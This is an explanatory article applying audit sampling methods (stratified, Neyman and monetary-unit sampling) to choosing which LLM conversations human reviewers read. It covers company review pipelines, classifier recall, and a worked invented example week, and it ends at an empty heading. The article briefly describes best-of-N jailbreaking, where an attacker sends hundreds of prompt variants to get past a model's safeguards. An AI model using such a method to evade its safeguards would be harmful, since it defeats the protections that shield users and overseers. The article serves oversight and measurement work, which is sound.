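# Using audit sampling to choose which LLM conversations people review

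## How auditors sample accounts and how conversations reach human reviewers

Audit sampling means examining some of the items in a set of financial records to reach a conclusion about all of them. An auditor who wants to know whether customers owe a company the amounts in its books can seldom check every invoice, so the auditor checks a sample. Companies that run chat models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, have a similar problem because their users produce far more conversations than employees could read. Automated classifiers (programs that score a text for signs of a particular kind of content) scan the conversations and mark a few as possible breaches of the company's rules, and people then read a small share.

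A *violation* is a conversation that a careful human review would find to break the stated policy, whether or not the classifier flagged it. A *flagged* conversation is one that the classifier has marked as a possible violation, and all others are *unflagged*. The *review budget* is the number of conversations that people can review in a given period, so reviewing more flagged conversations means reviewing fewer unflagged ones. Reviewers find many violations per hour by reading flagged conversations, but they learn nothing about the violations the classifier missed. Those are among the unflagged conversations, nearly all of which are harmless.

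Auditors have two main methods for choosing which items to examine. Stratified sampling divides the items into groups and draws a separate sample from each. Monetary-unit sampling gives each item a chance of selection in proportion to its recorded amount, so a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to enter the sample as a $1,000 one. The usual calculations for both methods assume a known population and independent selection, and neither assumption may hold for a chat log.

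### Why auditors sample, and how a sample can mislead them

In the United States, auditors of public companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose *AS 2315* covers sampling. The standard bases its case for sampling on a comparison between the time and money needed to examine all the data and the harm that a wrong conclusion from a sample could cause. If that comparison does not justify accepting any uncertainty, the auditor has to examine all the data. The PCAOB considers this rare, because an auditor owes readers of the accounts a reasonable basis for an opinion, not certainty.

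Auditors often know in advance that some items are more likely to be wrong, or are so large that a single error would matter by itself. They examine all of those items and sample from the rest. Before sampling, they may sort the rest into fairly uniform groups, for instance by recorded value, so that they can test fewer items.

The *population* is all the items in the account balance or class of transactions that the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. It has to suit the question, because an auditor who samples only an account's recorded items can't discover omitted ones. The auditor might instead sample later cash payments to look for unrecorded purchases, or shipping documents to look for unrecorded sales. Similarly, a company that reviewed every flagged conversation, but no others, would not find the violations its classifier missed.

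*Tolerable misstatement* is the most an account can be wrong by without making the financial statements, when combined with errors elsewhere, materially misstated, which means wrong enough to matter to their readers. The auditor compares it with the misstatement projected from a sample. Suppose an auditor checks every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000 among those 50 items. The projected overstatement for the population is 20 times that, or $60,000. In another of the PCAOB's examples, the account balance is $1 million, the tolerable misstatement is $50,000 and the projected misstatement is $10,000, so the auditor may be reasonably assured that the true misstatement is within the limit. If the projection were close to $50,000, the auditor might not be, because the true misstatement could easily exceed the limit.

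That possibility is *sampling risk*, the risk that a conclusion is wrong because the auditor examined only a sample. A sample can by chance contain proportionately more or fewer errors than the whole account, and the risk grows as the sample shrinks. *Nonsampling risk* is the risk that the conclusion is wrong for any other reason. For example, the auditor may choose a procedure that cannot settle the question, or examine a false document without recognising that it is false. Examining more items, or even all of them, does not reduce this risk. The PCAOB holds that good planning, supervision and firm-wide quality control can make nonsampling risk negligible. That claim is harder to apply to reviewers who must judge what a stranger meant in a chat.

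An amendment to paragraph .11, which defines nonsampling risk, takes effect on 15 December 2026. The current text refers to AS 1110, an older quality control standard that the PCAOB rescinds on the same day. QC 1000, the board's new standard for audit firms' quality control, also takes effect then. Late changes to QC 1000 did not change that date, according to Prickett (2026), in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*.

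Sampling risk covers two kinds of error. *Incorrect acceptance* means concluding from the sample that an account is not materially misstated when it is. *Incorrect rejection* is the opposite error, concluding that a sound account is materially misstated. Incorrect rejection mostly wastes time, because it leads the auditor to do more work, which would ordinarily correct the mistake. After an incorrect acceptance, nobody has a reason to look again. For a chat log, incorrect acceptance would mean concluding that the number of violations is within the acceptable limit when it is above it.

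The PCAOB also gives a numerical example for a control, which is a procedure that a company uses to prevent or detect errors, such as a required approval. An auditor who can tolerate a 5 percent failure rate and finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5 percent is acceptably low. If the true rate were exactly 5 percent, a random sample of 60 items would contain no failures with probability 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent. The auditor could not draw the same conclusion after finding two failures, because a population with a 5 percent failure rate produces two or fewer in 60 about 42 percent of the time.

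According to the PCAOB, population size has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small, so reviewing a tiny fraction of a large log can still be useful. The rarity of violations is a harder problem, because the PCAOB's examples use tolerable rates of 5 or 10 percent, and violations may occur in far fewer than 1 percent of conversations.

How much risk of incorrect acceptance an auditor can allow depends on what other evidence there is. An appendix to AS 2315 expresses this as a product:

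AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the overall risk that a material error remains after the audit. IR is how prone the account is to such an error before any controls are applied, CR is the risk that the company's own controls miss it, AP is the risk that the auditor's other procedures miss it, and TD is the risk of incorrect acceptance allowed for the sample. With AR at 5 percent, IR at 100 percent, CR at 50 percent and AP at 30 percent, TD is 0.05 / (1.0 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33 percent, so a modest sample is enough. If CR and AP are both 100 percent, TD falls to 5 percent and the auditor has to rely on the sample alone. A chat company has other evidence, such as user complaints, but unless it can estimate how often that evidence would expose a serious failure of the classifier, it also has to rely on the sample alone. The PCAOB offers this equation as an aid to thinking, not as a complete formula.

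### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, a post about preventing violence published on 28 April 2026, describes the company's review process. Automated systems first examine what users write and how they behave, using tools that include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. When these systems flag an account or a conversation, trained staff read the exchange and the conversation around it and look at the user's behaviour over time, because an automated signal may not capture intent.

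After assessing a flagged conversation, OpenAI staff may dismiss the flag or move it down the queue as low risk. If they find a violation serious enough for a ban, OpenAI tries to revoke access immediately, may ban the person's other accounts, and takes steps to prevent new ones. Users can appeal against enforcement decisions. Staff may also escalate the case to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to rate the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Very few cases get that far, with just over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to a company post summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

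OpenAI's April wording implies that a person assesses every flag. In *Transparency & content moderation*, updated a week later, OpenAI says only that the team "may review" flagged content, and it lists user reports as a second route to review alongside automated detection. This weaker wording fits better with outside reporting. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that works through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. OpenAI does not publish the number of flags or reviews, so the share of flags that a person reads is unknown.

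Google describes a similar process to its cloud customers. If safety classifiers detect suspicious activity, Google may log the customer's prompts, and authorised employees may assess the flagged ones. The company may also contact the customer and, if the abuse continues, suspend the account. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. For developers who use Gemini models directly, Google's *Additional usage policies* state that the employee who assesses flagged content can "confirm or correct the classification". This matters for sampling because each review then assesses the classifier as well as the user.

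Anthropic's rules are tighter for business customers who normally have it keep no data. When they use its most capable models, the company retains prompts and outputs for 30 days. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read those conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records every access. Anthropic gives an automated flag as an example of what allows access. It is unclear whether reviewers could also read a random sample of unflagged conversations, and a sampling plan would need to establish this.

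In September 2026, Anthropic announced a scheme that removes its own staff from the review process for some of these customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that flags go straight to the customer's reviewers, who may be the only people permitted to see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. Anthropic still values human review of flags because reviewers confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but under this scheme the people who could measure the classifier's errors work for the customer.

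People also read chats for reasons unrelated to policy. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. This reading does not use the review budget, and its results provide little information about violations unless the readers apply the same policy as the reviewers.

### Catching violations and measuring them

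Human review can catch violations so that the company can act on the conversation and its user. It can also help the company estimate how many violations there are, including in conversations that nobody read. The review paths of OpenAI and Google begin with a flag or a report, which suits catching violations.

Catching violations and measuring them require different ways of choosing conversations. A reviewer who wants to catch violations should read the conversations that are most dangerous or most likely to be violations, because reading random ones would nearly always waste time. Measurement requires random selection in which every conversation in the population has a known chance above zero of being selected. This chance, called the *inclusion probability*, determines how many unread conversations each reviewed one represents. That number can't be calculated for a thousand conversations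 taken from the top of a queue, however many violations they contain. The PCAOB has a related rule for auditors that all items in the population should have an opportunity to be selected.

Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, a short page that was online by May 2024, described queuing human reviews to audit the company's automated systems and decide edge cases. It did not specify whether those audits covered content that the classifiers had passed as harmless. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) distinguishes enforcement from monitoring "to understand the prevalence of particular harms". The monitoring tools it describes are largely automated. One groups conversations into broad topics, and another summarizes individual interactions and checks the summaries for account-level problems. The tools described do not include a random sample for people to read.

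Published enforcement figures come from efforts to catch misuse, and they make poor measurements. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The number of bans could rise because misuse grew or because detection improved. It also counts accounts rather than conversations, and some bans may concern where a user lives, since Anthropic also enforces its regional rules by banning accounts. About 11 percent of appeals succeeded, but that does not estimate the share of all bans that were wrong, because someone banned by mistake has more reason to appeal than a fraudster with a spare account.

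*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of each day's views that went to content that violates a policy. The team draws a random daily sample in which an item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the company's safety models. A small constant in the formula keeps every item's chance above zero, including items that have no score yet. To calculate the estimate, the team divides by the chance of selection, so an item that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counts for a tenth as much. The risk score affects only which items are sampled. A large language model, which the team checks against human judgement, decides whether those items violate the policy.

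Monetary-unit sampling follows the same principle but uses dollars where Pinterest uses views and scores. Pinterest doesn't call its method monetary-unit sampling, however, and it samples posts that many people see rather than private conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not mention monetary-unit sampling in their accounts of how they review chats, and its use on chat logs is a proposal rather than a documented practice.

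### Where the audit terms fit a chat log

Some of the auditor's terms carry over to chat logs almost unchanged, and others fit badly.

| Audit term | Counterpart in a chat log | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population: all items in an account | All conversations in the period | Weak | Some conversations may have no stored record |
| Item, such as an invoice | One conversation | Weak | Some violations show only across several conversations |
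| Recorded amount | None; perhaps a risk score or a severity rating | Weak | A conversation has no value in dollars |
| Misstatement in an item | Violation | Weak | A misstatement has a size, while a violation is a yes-or-no judgement under a policy |
| Tolerable misstatement | Largest acceptable number or weight of violations | Weak | Auditors derive theirs from the financial statements; a chat company must choose its own |
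| Control, such as a required approval | The classifier | Good | Both exist to stop or detect errors |
| Failure of the control | A violation that the classifier did not flag | Good | A sample can estimate the rate of either |
| Item examined in full, outside the sample | Flagged conversation of top severity | Good | One miss could be too costly |
| Sampling risk | The same | Good | The mathematics of chance is the same |
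| Nonsampling risk | A reviewer's mistake, or an unsuitable review procedure | Good in kind | Its size may be much larger |
| Incorrect acceptance | Concluding that violations are within the limit when they exceed it | Good | It needs a limit, which is the weak part |
| Incorrect rejection | Concluding that violations exceed the limit when they do not | Good | As above |

The comparison in the item row is weak because, as OpenAI notes, a message can look harmless alone but form part of a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. A reviewer who draws a single attempt may see only an odd request. An invoice can also be part of a larger fraud, but an auditor can still compare its amount with the order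 and the delivery note.

The most serious problem with applying monetary-unit sampling to chat logs is that conversations have no recorded amount, whereas an invoice has one before the audit begins. The obvious substitute is the classifier's own score, but the classifier is what the audit is testing.

### The example week

We can compare the methods on the same invented case, the *example week*. A company has a log of 1,000,000 conversations and can review 2,000 of them. Its classifier has scored every conversation and flagged 10,000, and the scores divide the log into four groups.

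| Group | Conversations | Share that are violations | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: flagged, top severity | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| B: flagged, all others | 9,800 | 30% | 2,940 |
| C: unflagged, middling scores | 90,000 | 1% | 900 |
| D: unflagged, low scores | 900,000 | 0.02% | 180 |
| Whole log | 1,000,000 | 0.418% | 4,180 |

The numbers in this example are made up. A real reviewer would know the second column, because the classifier produces it, but would have to estimate the third and fourth. The example includes their true values so that readers can compare each method's estimate with them. The basic version also assumes that the log is complete and that reviewers make no mistakes.

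The classifier flagged 3,100 of the 4,180 violations, so its *recall* (the share of all violations that it flagged) is 74 percent. Only 31 percent of its flags are violations, so reviewers have many false alarms to clear. The other 1,080 violations are among 990,000 unflagged conversations. Group D contains more violations than Group A, 180 against 160, but they are much harder to find. A reviewer who picks conversations at random needs on average fewer than two reviews to find a violation in Group A, about three in Group B, 100 in Group C and 5,000 in Group D. Reviewers who spent the whole budget on Group D would most likely find no violations.

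The budget covers a fifth of the flagged conversations, or 0.2 percent of the log. Two extreme ways of dividing it show how much the best choice for catching violations differs from the best choice for measuring them. The allocation formulas of stratified sampling produce divisions between these extremes. Suppose first that the company only wants to catch violations. It uses its 2,000 reviews on all 200 conversations in Group A and a random 1,800 from Group B, and expects a high yield of 160 + 540 = 700 violations. These reviews also give a fair estimate of how often the flags are right, but they give no information about the 1,080 violations that the classifier missed, so the company can't use them to estimate recall.

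If the company instead draws its 2,000 reviews at random from the whole log, about 20 of them will be flagged conversations, and reviewers can expect to find 8.4 violations. The company would miss almost all the violations it would otherwise have caught, but it would get an unbiased, though rough, estimate of the total. Each violation in the sample stands for 500 in the log, so eight violations would give an estimate of 4,000, which is close to the truth. But in about three weeks out of ten, chance alone would produce either five or fewer violations, for an estimate of at most 2,500, or twelve or more, for an estimate of at least 6,000.

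## Dividing conversations into strata and sharing out the reviews

Stratified sampling gives the company a range of plans between reading only flagged conversations and reading conversations at random. Reviewers sample from non-overlapping groups called *strata*. Some groups may be too important to review only a sample of, so the company has to pick those out first.

### Reading all of group A

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* lets auditors test every item, specific items, or a sample. They can combine these methods, for example by testing every item in one stratum and sampling the others. Testing every item suits a small number of high-value items, or a serious risk for which the other methods would not give enough evidence.

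Under the PCAOB's test, an auditor examines an item in full when they can't justify accepting any sampling risk on it. If the tolerable misstatement is $50,000, an error in a single $60,000 invoice could exceed it, and a sample might leave that invoice out.

Group A, the flagged conversations with the highest severity, is the nearest equivalent in the example week. If reviewers read only a random half of it, they would miss about 80 of the most dangerous violations. Reading all 200 takes a tenth of the review budget and leaves 1,800 reviews for the other groups.

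Auditors project a sample's errors only to the items they sampled from, then add the errors they found in the items they examined in full. The company would likewise add group A's 160 violations to its estimate for groups B, C and D. Auditors also usually set a lower tolerable misstatement for the sampled part of an account than for the whole, to leave room for errors in the rest of the account. If the company could accept 5,000 violations a week, the 160 in group A would leave a limit of 4,840 for the rest of the log.

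The comparison is weak in one respect, because the classifier's score is only an estimate of how severe a conversation is. An invoice can't be overstated by more than its recorded amount, so the auditor can be sure that no small invoice contains a large overstatement. But a very dangerous conversation with a low score would be in group D, and reading all of group A would not find it.

### Hand-picked items and items that software flags

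Auditors often test items because they look suspicious or unusual, or because similar items have been wrong before. The PCAOB does not count this as sampling, and it does not let auditors project the results to the whole population. Suppose reviewers chose the 309 worst-looking conversations in group B and found 250 violations. Applying that rate to all 9,800 conversations would give about 7,900 violations, but the group has only 2,940. The rate is too high because the reviewers were good at choosing, and nobody can tell from the 250 how much their skill raised it.

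If reviewers instead draw 309 conversations at random from group B, the company can project the result to that whole group. It still can't project the result to groups C and D, which the classifier separated from B because their conversations looked different.

Auditors now use software much as conversation reviewers use a classifier, searching whole accounts for items that meet some criterion, such as sales whose shipping and invoice dates do not match. These searches can return hundreds of items. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) addresses them, after its inspectors found audits in which firms failed to evaluate such items properly. The amendments apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

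Several commenters on the draft asked whether auditors could sample the items that software picked out or had to test them all. The PCAOB declined to prescribe either. The method auditors choose must give them enough evidence for the purpose of the test. They may sometimes deal with items as a group, for example when differences between invoices and payments all come from changes in exchange rates. On this reading, a company could reasonably sample group B rather than read every flag, if it could accept the risk of leaving some violations unread.

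Under the PCAOB's amended *AS 2301*, an auditor who tests specific items should also determine whether there is a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement among the remaining items and, if there is, test for it. This rule does not bind chat companies, but one that followed it would have to look beyond the conversations it flagged, because groups C and D contain 1,080 violations.

Commenters also asked whether an auditor could stop if the software searched an entire account and found nothing. The PCAOB would not give a general answer. In its example, software compares invoiced and shipped quantities using the company's own records. Even after that search, the auditor may need to examine a sample of outside documents, such as customers' purchase orders. Similarly, a low number of flags is weak evidence that a chat log has few violations, since a failing classifier could also produce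 few flags.

### Estimating a total from several samples

To estimate the number of violations in groups B, C and D, the company multiplies each group's size by the share of violations in that group's sample, and adds the results:

estimated violations = N_B × p_B + N_C × p_C + N_D × p_D

N is the number of conversations in a group, and p is the share of sampled conversations that reviewers judge to be violations. Suppose reviewers find 93 violations among 309 conversations from group B, 6 among 616 from group C, and none among 875 from group D. Multiplying N by p for each group gives estimates of about 2,950, 877 and zero violations. Adding the 160 violations from group A brings the total to about 3,986, compared with a true figure of 4,180.

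Each violation found in group B represents about 32 violations in that group, each one in group C about 146, and each one in group D about 1,029. These weights are the group sizes divided by the sample sizes, so they correct for reviewers reading a far larger share of group B than of group D. If the company instead applied the violation rate in the combined sample (99 in 1,800, or 5.5 percent) to all three groups, it would estimate about 55,000 violations.

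The weighted estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over all the samples the company could have drawn equals the true total. Individual estimates will still miss. The usual measure of how far is the *standard error*, which is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, and is the square root of the estimate's variance. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the variance for a stratified estimate of a proportion. For a total, it becomes:

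variance = sum over the groups of N² × (1 − n/N) × S² / n

Here n is the number of reviews in a group, and S is the standard deviation within the group. For a yes-or-no judgement, S is very nearly √(p(1 − p)), where p is now the group's true share of violations. S is largest when half the conversations are violations and close to zero when nearly all or nearly none are. In the example week, it is 0.458 in group B, 0.0995 in group C and 0.0141 in group D.

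The factor (1 − n/N) is zero when reviewers read a whole group, so group A adds no sampling error. The factor has little effect when the sample is a small part of the group, and the calculations below leave it out.

### Four ways to share out the reviews

The simplest rule is *equal allocation*, which gives every group the same number of reviews. *Proportional allocation* gives each group a share of the reviews equal to its share of the conversations. Group D holds 90 percent of the conversations outside group A, so it would get about 1,620 of the 1,800 reviews.

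*Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the smallest variance for a fixed number of reviews. It gives each group reviews in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation:

n_h = n × N_h × S_h / (sum of N × S over all groups)

The subscript h stands for any one group, and n is the total number of reviews. The rule follows from how much one more review in a group would lower the variance. That amount is about Nₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ², where nₕ is the number of reviews the group already has. If it is larger in one group than in another, the company can improve the estimate by moving a review from the group with the smaller amount to the group with the larger one. No move helps once the amounts are equal, which happens when every group's nₕ is proportional to its Nₕ × Sₕ.

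For groups B, C and D, N × S is about 4,491, 8,955 and 12,727, so their shares of the 1,800 reviews are 308.9, 615.9 and 875.3. Neyman allocation rarely gives whole numbers, as Wright notes in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms* (2016), but rounding to 309, 616 and 875 makes almost no difference here. Group D gets the most reviews even though almost all its conversations are harmless, because it is so large that a small error in its estimated violation rate changes the estimated total by hundreds of violations.

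Some reviews may also cost more than others. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, part of the manual for a statistics program, gives a version of the rule that divides each group's N × S by the square root of the cost of one review. Suppose a group B conversation takes four times as long to review as an unflagged one, because reviewers have to check the user's history. The company would then halve group B's weight. With the same reviewer hours as the plan above, it could do about 200 reviews in group B, 796 in group C and 1,132 in group D, and the standard error would fall from 617 to 587.

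The table compares several ways of using the 1,800 reviews when every review costs the same. The last column shows how many violations reviewers can expect to find in groups B, C and D, excluding group A's 160.

| Plan | Reviews in B | Reviews in C | Reviews in D | Standard error | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 18 | about 162 | about 1,620 | 1,491 | 7 |
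| Proportional | 18 | 162 | 1,620 | 1,318 | 7 |
| Equal | 600 | 600 | 600 | 661 | 186 |
| Neyman | 309 | 616 | 875 | 617 | 99 |
| Half to B, the rest by Neyman | 900 | 372 | 528 | 738 | 274 |
| 1,500 to B, the rest by Neyman | 1,500 | 124 | 176 | 1,257 | 451 |
| All to B | 1,800 | 0 | 0 | No estimate | 540 |

Neyman allocation cuts the standard error to about 41 percent of its value under simple random sampling. Reviewers would have to read about 10,500 conversations to get the same precision from simple random sampling. The *design effect* is the variance under the design used divided by the variance under simple random sampling of the same size. It is 0.17 for Neyman allocation and 0.78 for proportional allocation.

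Even the Neyman plan has a 95 percent margin of error of about 1,200 violations (twice the standard error), which is 30 percent of the true total of 4,020 in the three groups. Reducing the margin to 20 percent would take about 4,070 reviews with Neyman allocation, or 23,800 with simple random sampling.

Reading group A in full makes the estimate slightly less precise. If the company cared only about the estimate and applied Neyman's rule to all four groups, it would give group A about 6 of the 2,000 reviews and get a standard error of 587. It accepts a standard error of 617 because it wants to catch the violations in group A.

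### A standard error can mislead when violations are rare

A standard error of 617 describes the average over many weeks but is a poor guide to any single week. With 875 reviews in group D, reviewers find no violations in about 84 percent of weeks. The estimate for the group is then zero, although there may still be violations. In most of the other weeks they find one, which adds 1,029 to the total. The estimate for group D is therefore nearly always either zero or about a thousand, when the true figure is 180.

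The company does not know the true rates, so it would also have to estimate the standard error from its sample. If reviewers find nothing in group D, the sample standard deviation for that group is zero, and the company would report a standard error of about 440 instead of 617, making its estimate look more precise in the weeks when it had learned least about group D.

Researchers met the same difficulty in accounts where few items were wrong. The National Academies' *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing* summarises several simulation studies. Baker and Copeland (1979) tested a stratified method on four sets of accounting records and found that its stated confidence was unreliable when error rates were low. Beck (1980) concluded that stratifying did not reliably bring the actual confidence close to the stated one. Frost and Tamura (1986) found that related methods performed poorly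 because the many items with no error made the distribution lopsided. Unlike a simple count of violations, these methods used the recorded amounts to improve the estimate, but a chat log has even more items with no error.

Choi and colleagues avoid this problem by using Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds whatever the violation rates are, and show that proportional allocation makes the bound as tight as possible. However, the resulting guarantee is too weak to help here. With 1,800 reviews and 95 percent confidence, it puts the estimated rate within 3.2 percentage points of the true rate. That is useful for a test on which a model gets 80 percent of answers right, but in the example week it is a margin of 32,000 violations either way, when the true number is 4,020.

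### The price of measuring

Under the Neyman plan, reviewers catch about 99 violations in groups B, C and D. If all 1,800 reviews went to group B, reviewers would catch about 540. Producing the estimate therefore leaves about 441 more violations uncaught each week, and some of those may involve people who go on to do harm. But if the company reviewed only group B and its classifier started to miss twice as many violations, the review results would look the same.

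Plans near the best one lose little precision. Equal allocation has a standard error 7 percent higher than Neyman's and catches nearly twice as many violations. Moving half of the reviews to group B raises the standard error by a fifth and catches nearly three times as many. Proportional allocation is a bad choice for this log, both for precision and for catching violations. If the company assigned 1,500 reviews to group B instead, it would catch 451 violations rather than 7 and have a slightly lower standard error.

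The company can miss even fewer violations for the sake of measurement if it measures over a longer period. Suppose it gives 1,500 reviews to group B every week and divides the other 300 between groups C and D. One week's estimate has a standard error of 1,257, but the average of five independent weekly estimates has a standard error of about 562, which is better than a single week under the Neyman plan. Reviewers also catch about 451 violations in each of those weeks. The drawback is that a classifier that suddenly got worse could go unnoticed for a month or more, so a company that had just changed its classifier or released a new model would have reason to assign more reviews to groups C and D for a while.

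### Cutting strata from classifier scores

The groups in the example week were given, but a real company has to decide where to divide its range of conversation scores into strata. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) compares three ways of doing this. *Equal-width* cuts divide the range into equal intervals, such as 0 to 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.5. *Quantile* cuts put the same number of items in each stratum. An *oracle* method finds the cuts that give the lowest variance, but it needs the true label of every item, so it serves only as a benchmark. In the paper's tests, quantile cuts did better than equal-width ones and came close to the oracle when there were enough strata.

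A few quantile strata would be too coarse when violations are very rare. In the example week, four equal strata would hold 250,000 conversations each, and the top one would mix all of groups A, B and C with 150,000 conversations from group D. If group D's violations were spread evenly over its scores, 2,000 reviews under Neyman allocation would give a standard error of about 941, compared with 587 for the original four groups. A company should therefore use many strata, or use narrower ones among the high scores, where violations are concentrated.

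The model that sorts conversations into strata can differ from the one that flags them. A second model may detect violations that the first one missed, and could split group D into a small part with most of its violations and a large part with very few. Reviewers would still have to sample the large part, since the second model also makes mistakes.

Wei and colleagues stress that a poor classifier does not bias the estimate, because people make the final judgement on every sampled item and the classifier's scores only decide which stratum it belongs to. This holds as long as the company assigns conversations to strata before reviewers start, does not move them after reading them, and samples at random from every stratum.

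Precision does depend on the classifier. Suppose the scores were worthless, so that the 4,020 violations were spread evenly over groups B, C and D. Proportional allocation would then do as well as simple random sampling, with a standard error of 1,491. But a company that kept the Neyman plan would have only 875 reviews in a group that held 90 percent of the violations, and its standard error would rise to about 1,940. Proportional allocation is the safe choice for a company that knows nothing about its classifier, because it is almost never worse than simple random sampling. Neyman allocation can be much more precise, but only if the assumed rates are roughly right.

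### Tests on comments and exam answers

Wei and colleagues tested stratified sampling on a problem similar to the chat company's. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report both precision, the share of removed items that broke the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking items that were removed. Precision is easy to estimate from a sample of removed items, but estimating recall means searching for violations among everything the system left up.

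They used 1.7 million comments from news sites. At least ten people had already labelled each comment as toxic or not, and about 100,000 were toxic. To imitate a moderation system, they built a filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. Its precision was 58 percent and its recall 33 percent. It classified nearly 95 percent of comments correctly, but this means little because a filter that removed nothing would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

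Of the comments that remained after filtering, 4.1 percent were toxic. The task was to estimate that share to within a fifth of its value with 95 percent confidence, which takes about 2,250 labels with simple random sampling. Wei and colleagues trained a separate language model on 100,000 other comments and used its scores to divide the remaining comments into strata. The best design reduced the number of labels needed by up to half, while the worst did no better than simple random sampling. A real company could not have run this comparison, because it requires knowing every label in advance.

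They then applied the method to six Reddit communities, looking for personal attacks that moderators had not removed. Stratifying reduced the number of labels needed by 15 to 42 percent, even though they had trained the model on comments from a different community. In the legal advice community, where attacks were rarest, the method still needed about 5,000 labels.

Neyman allocation saves more reviews in the example week, where it is as precise as random sampling with nearly six times as many reviews, partly because the invented classifier separates the groups very well. Violations are also much rarer in the example, at about 0.1 percent of unflagged conversations against 4.1 percent of unfiltered comments. Wei and colleagues calculate that at 0.1 percent, simple random sampling needs about 96,000 labels to reach the same relative precision, so even a large saving leaves many conversations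 to review.

In October 2026, Choi and colleagues compared the allocation rules for estimating how often AI models answer exam questions correctly when people can check only some of the answers. They used a benchmark with known answers and made strata from each model's stated confidence in its answers. They repeated the sampling 5,000 times for GPT-5.5, which got 80.5 percent of about 8,000 questions right. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations.

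The models' stated confidence was often badly wrong. On a second benchmark, which included images, one model's average confidence was nearly 60 points higher than its accuracy. The stratified estimates for GPT-5.5 still had almost no bias, which supports the argument that poor scores make an estimate less precise but don't bias it.

Equal allocation did worst in this experiment, but in the example week it nearly matches Neyman allocation, and proportional allocation does badly. The results differ because of the error rates. GPT-5.5 stated high confidence for most of its answers, so most questions fell into one or two large strata, and equal allocation wasted labels on the small ones. Wrong answers were common enough that the large strata also needed many labels. In the chat log, the largest group has almost no violations, so its standard deviation is about a thirtieth of group B's. The exam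 result is therefore not a good reason for a company to use proportional allocation. Stratifying also gained less in the exam experiment, since simple random sampling with 200 labels would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points.

### Pilot samples

Neyman allocation needs each stratum's standard deviation, which depends on the violation rate the company is trying to estimate. The usual solution is a *pilot sample*. Reviewers first read a small random sample from every stratum, and the company uses the results to allocate the remaining reviews. In tests by Wei and colleagues, this did better than equal allocation, though with too many strata the pilots used up labels that would have been more useful elsewhere.

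A small pilot will often contain no violations. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the group would get no further reviews. Choi and colleagues avoid this by adding half a violation and half a non-violation to each pilot's count. Wei and colleagues add one of each.

These corrections are too large for violations as rare as those in group D. Suppose reviewers read 50 pilot conversations from each of groups B, C and D, and find 15 violations in group B and none in the others. Adding half a violation makes the estimated rate for group D about 1 percent, when the true rate is 0.02 percent. The company would then give group D about 1,434 of the remaining 1,650 reviews and group B only 73. The standard error would be about 970 with the two-stage method that Choi and colleagues use, compared with 661 for equal allocation without a pilot. Wei and colleagues found that larger pilots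 help when violations are rare, but a pilot would need thousands of conversations from group D to measure its rate well.

Pooling a group's pilot and later reviews tends to give too low an estimate when violations are rare. A group whose pilot happens to contain several violations gets more reviews, which bring its average back towards the true rate, while a group whose pilot contains none gets fewer, so its low result has more influence. Choi and colleagues remove this bias by counting the pilot's violations as they are and using only the later reviews to estimate the rate among conversations outside the pilot.

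A company that reviews conversations every week can use the results of past weeks instead of running a separate pilot. It could pool several months of reviews to get a usable rate for group D. It should fix the allocation before drawing the new sample, so that the simple stratified estimate stays unbiased. The rates do not need to be exact. If the company believed that group D's rate was twice its true value, it would give the three groups 257, 513 and 1,030 reviews, and the standard error would rise only from 617 to 626. Past rates become a poor guide when users find a new way around the classifier. Auditors face a similar problem when a sample contains more errors than they planned for, and the PCAOB expects them to revise their assessment of the risk and consider changing their other tests.

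## How monetary-unit sampling works in a financial audit

In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor draws individual dollars from an account and examines the invoices that contain them. Larger invoices contain more dollars, so they are more likely to be selected. The auditor doesn't have to divide the account into groups and decide how many items to draw from each, as in stratified sampling. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a 1989 survey, describes the method and the long search for a reliable way to interpret its results.

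### Selecting dollars

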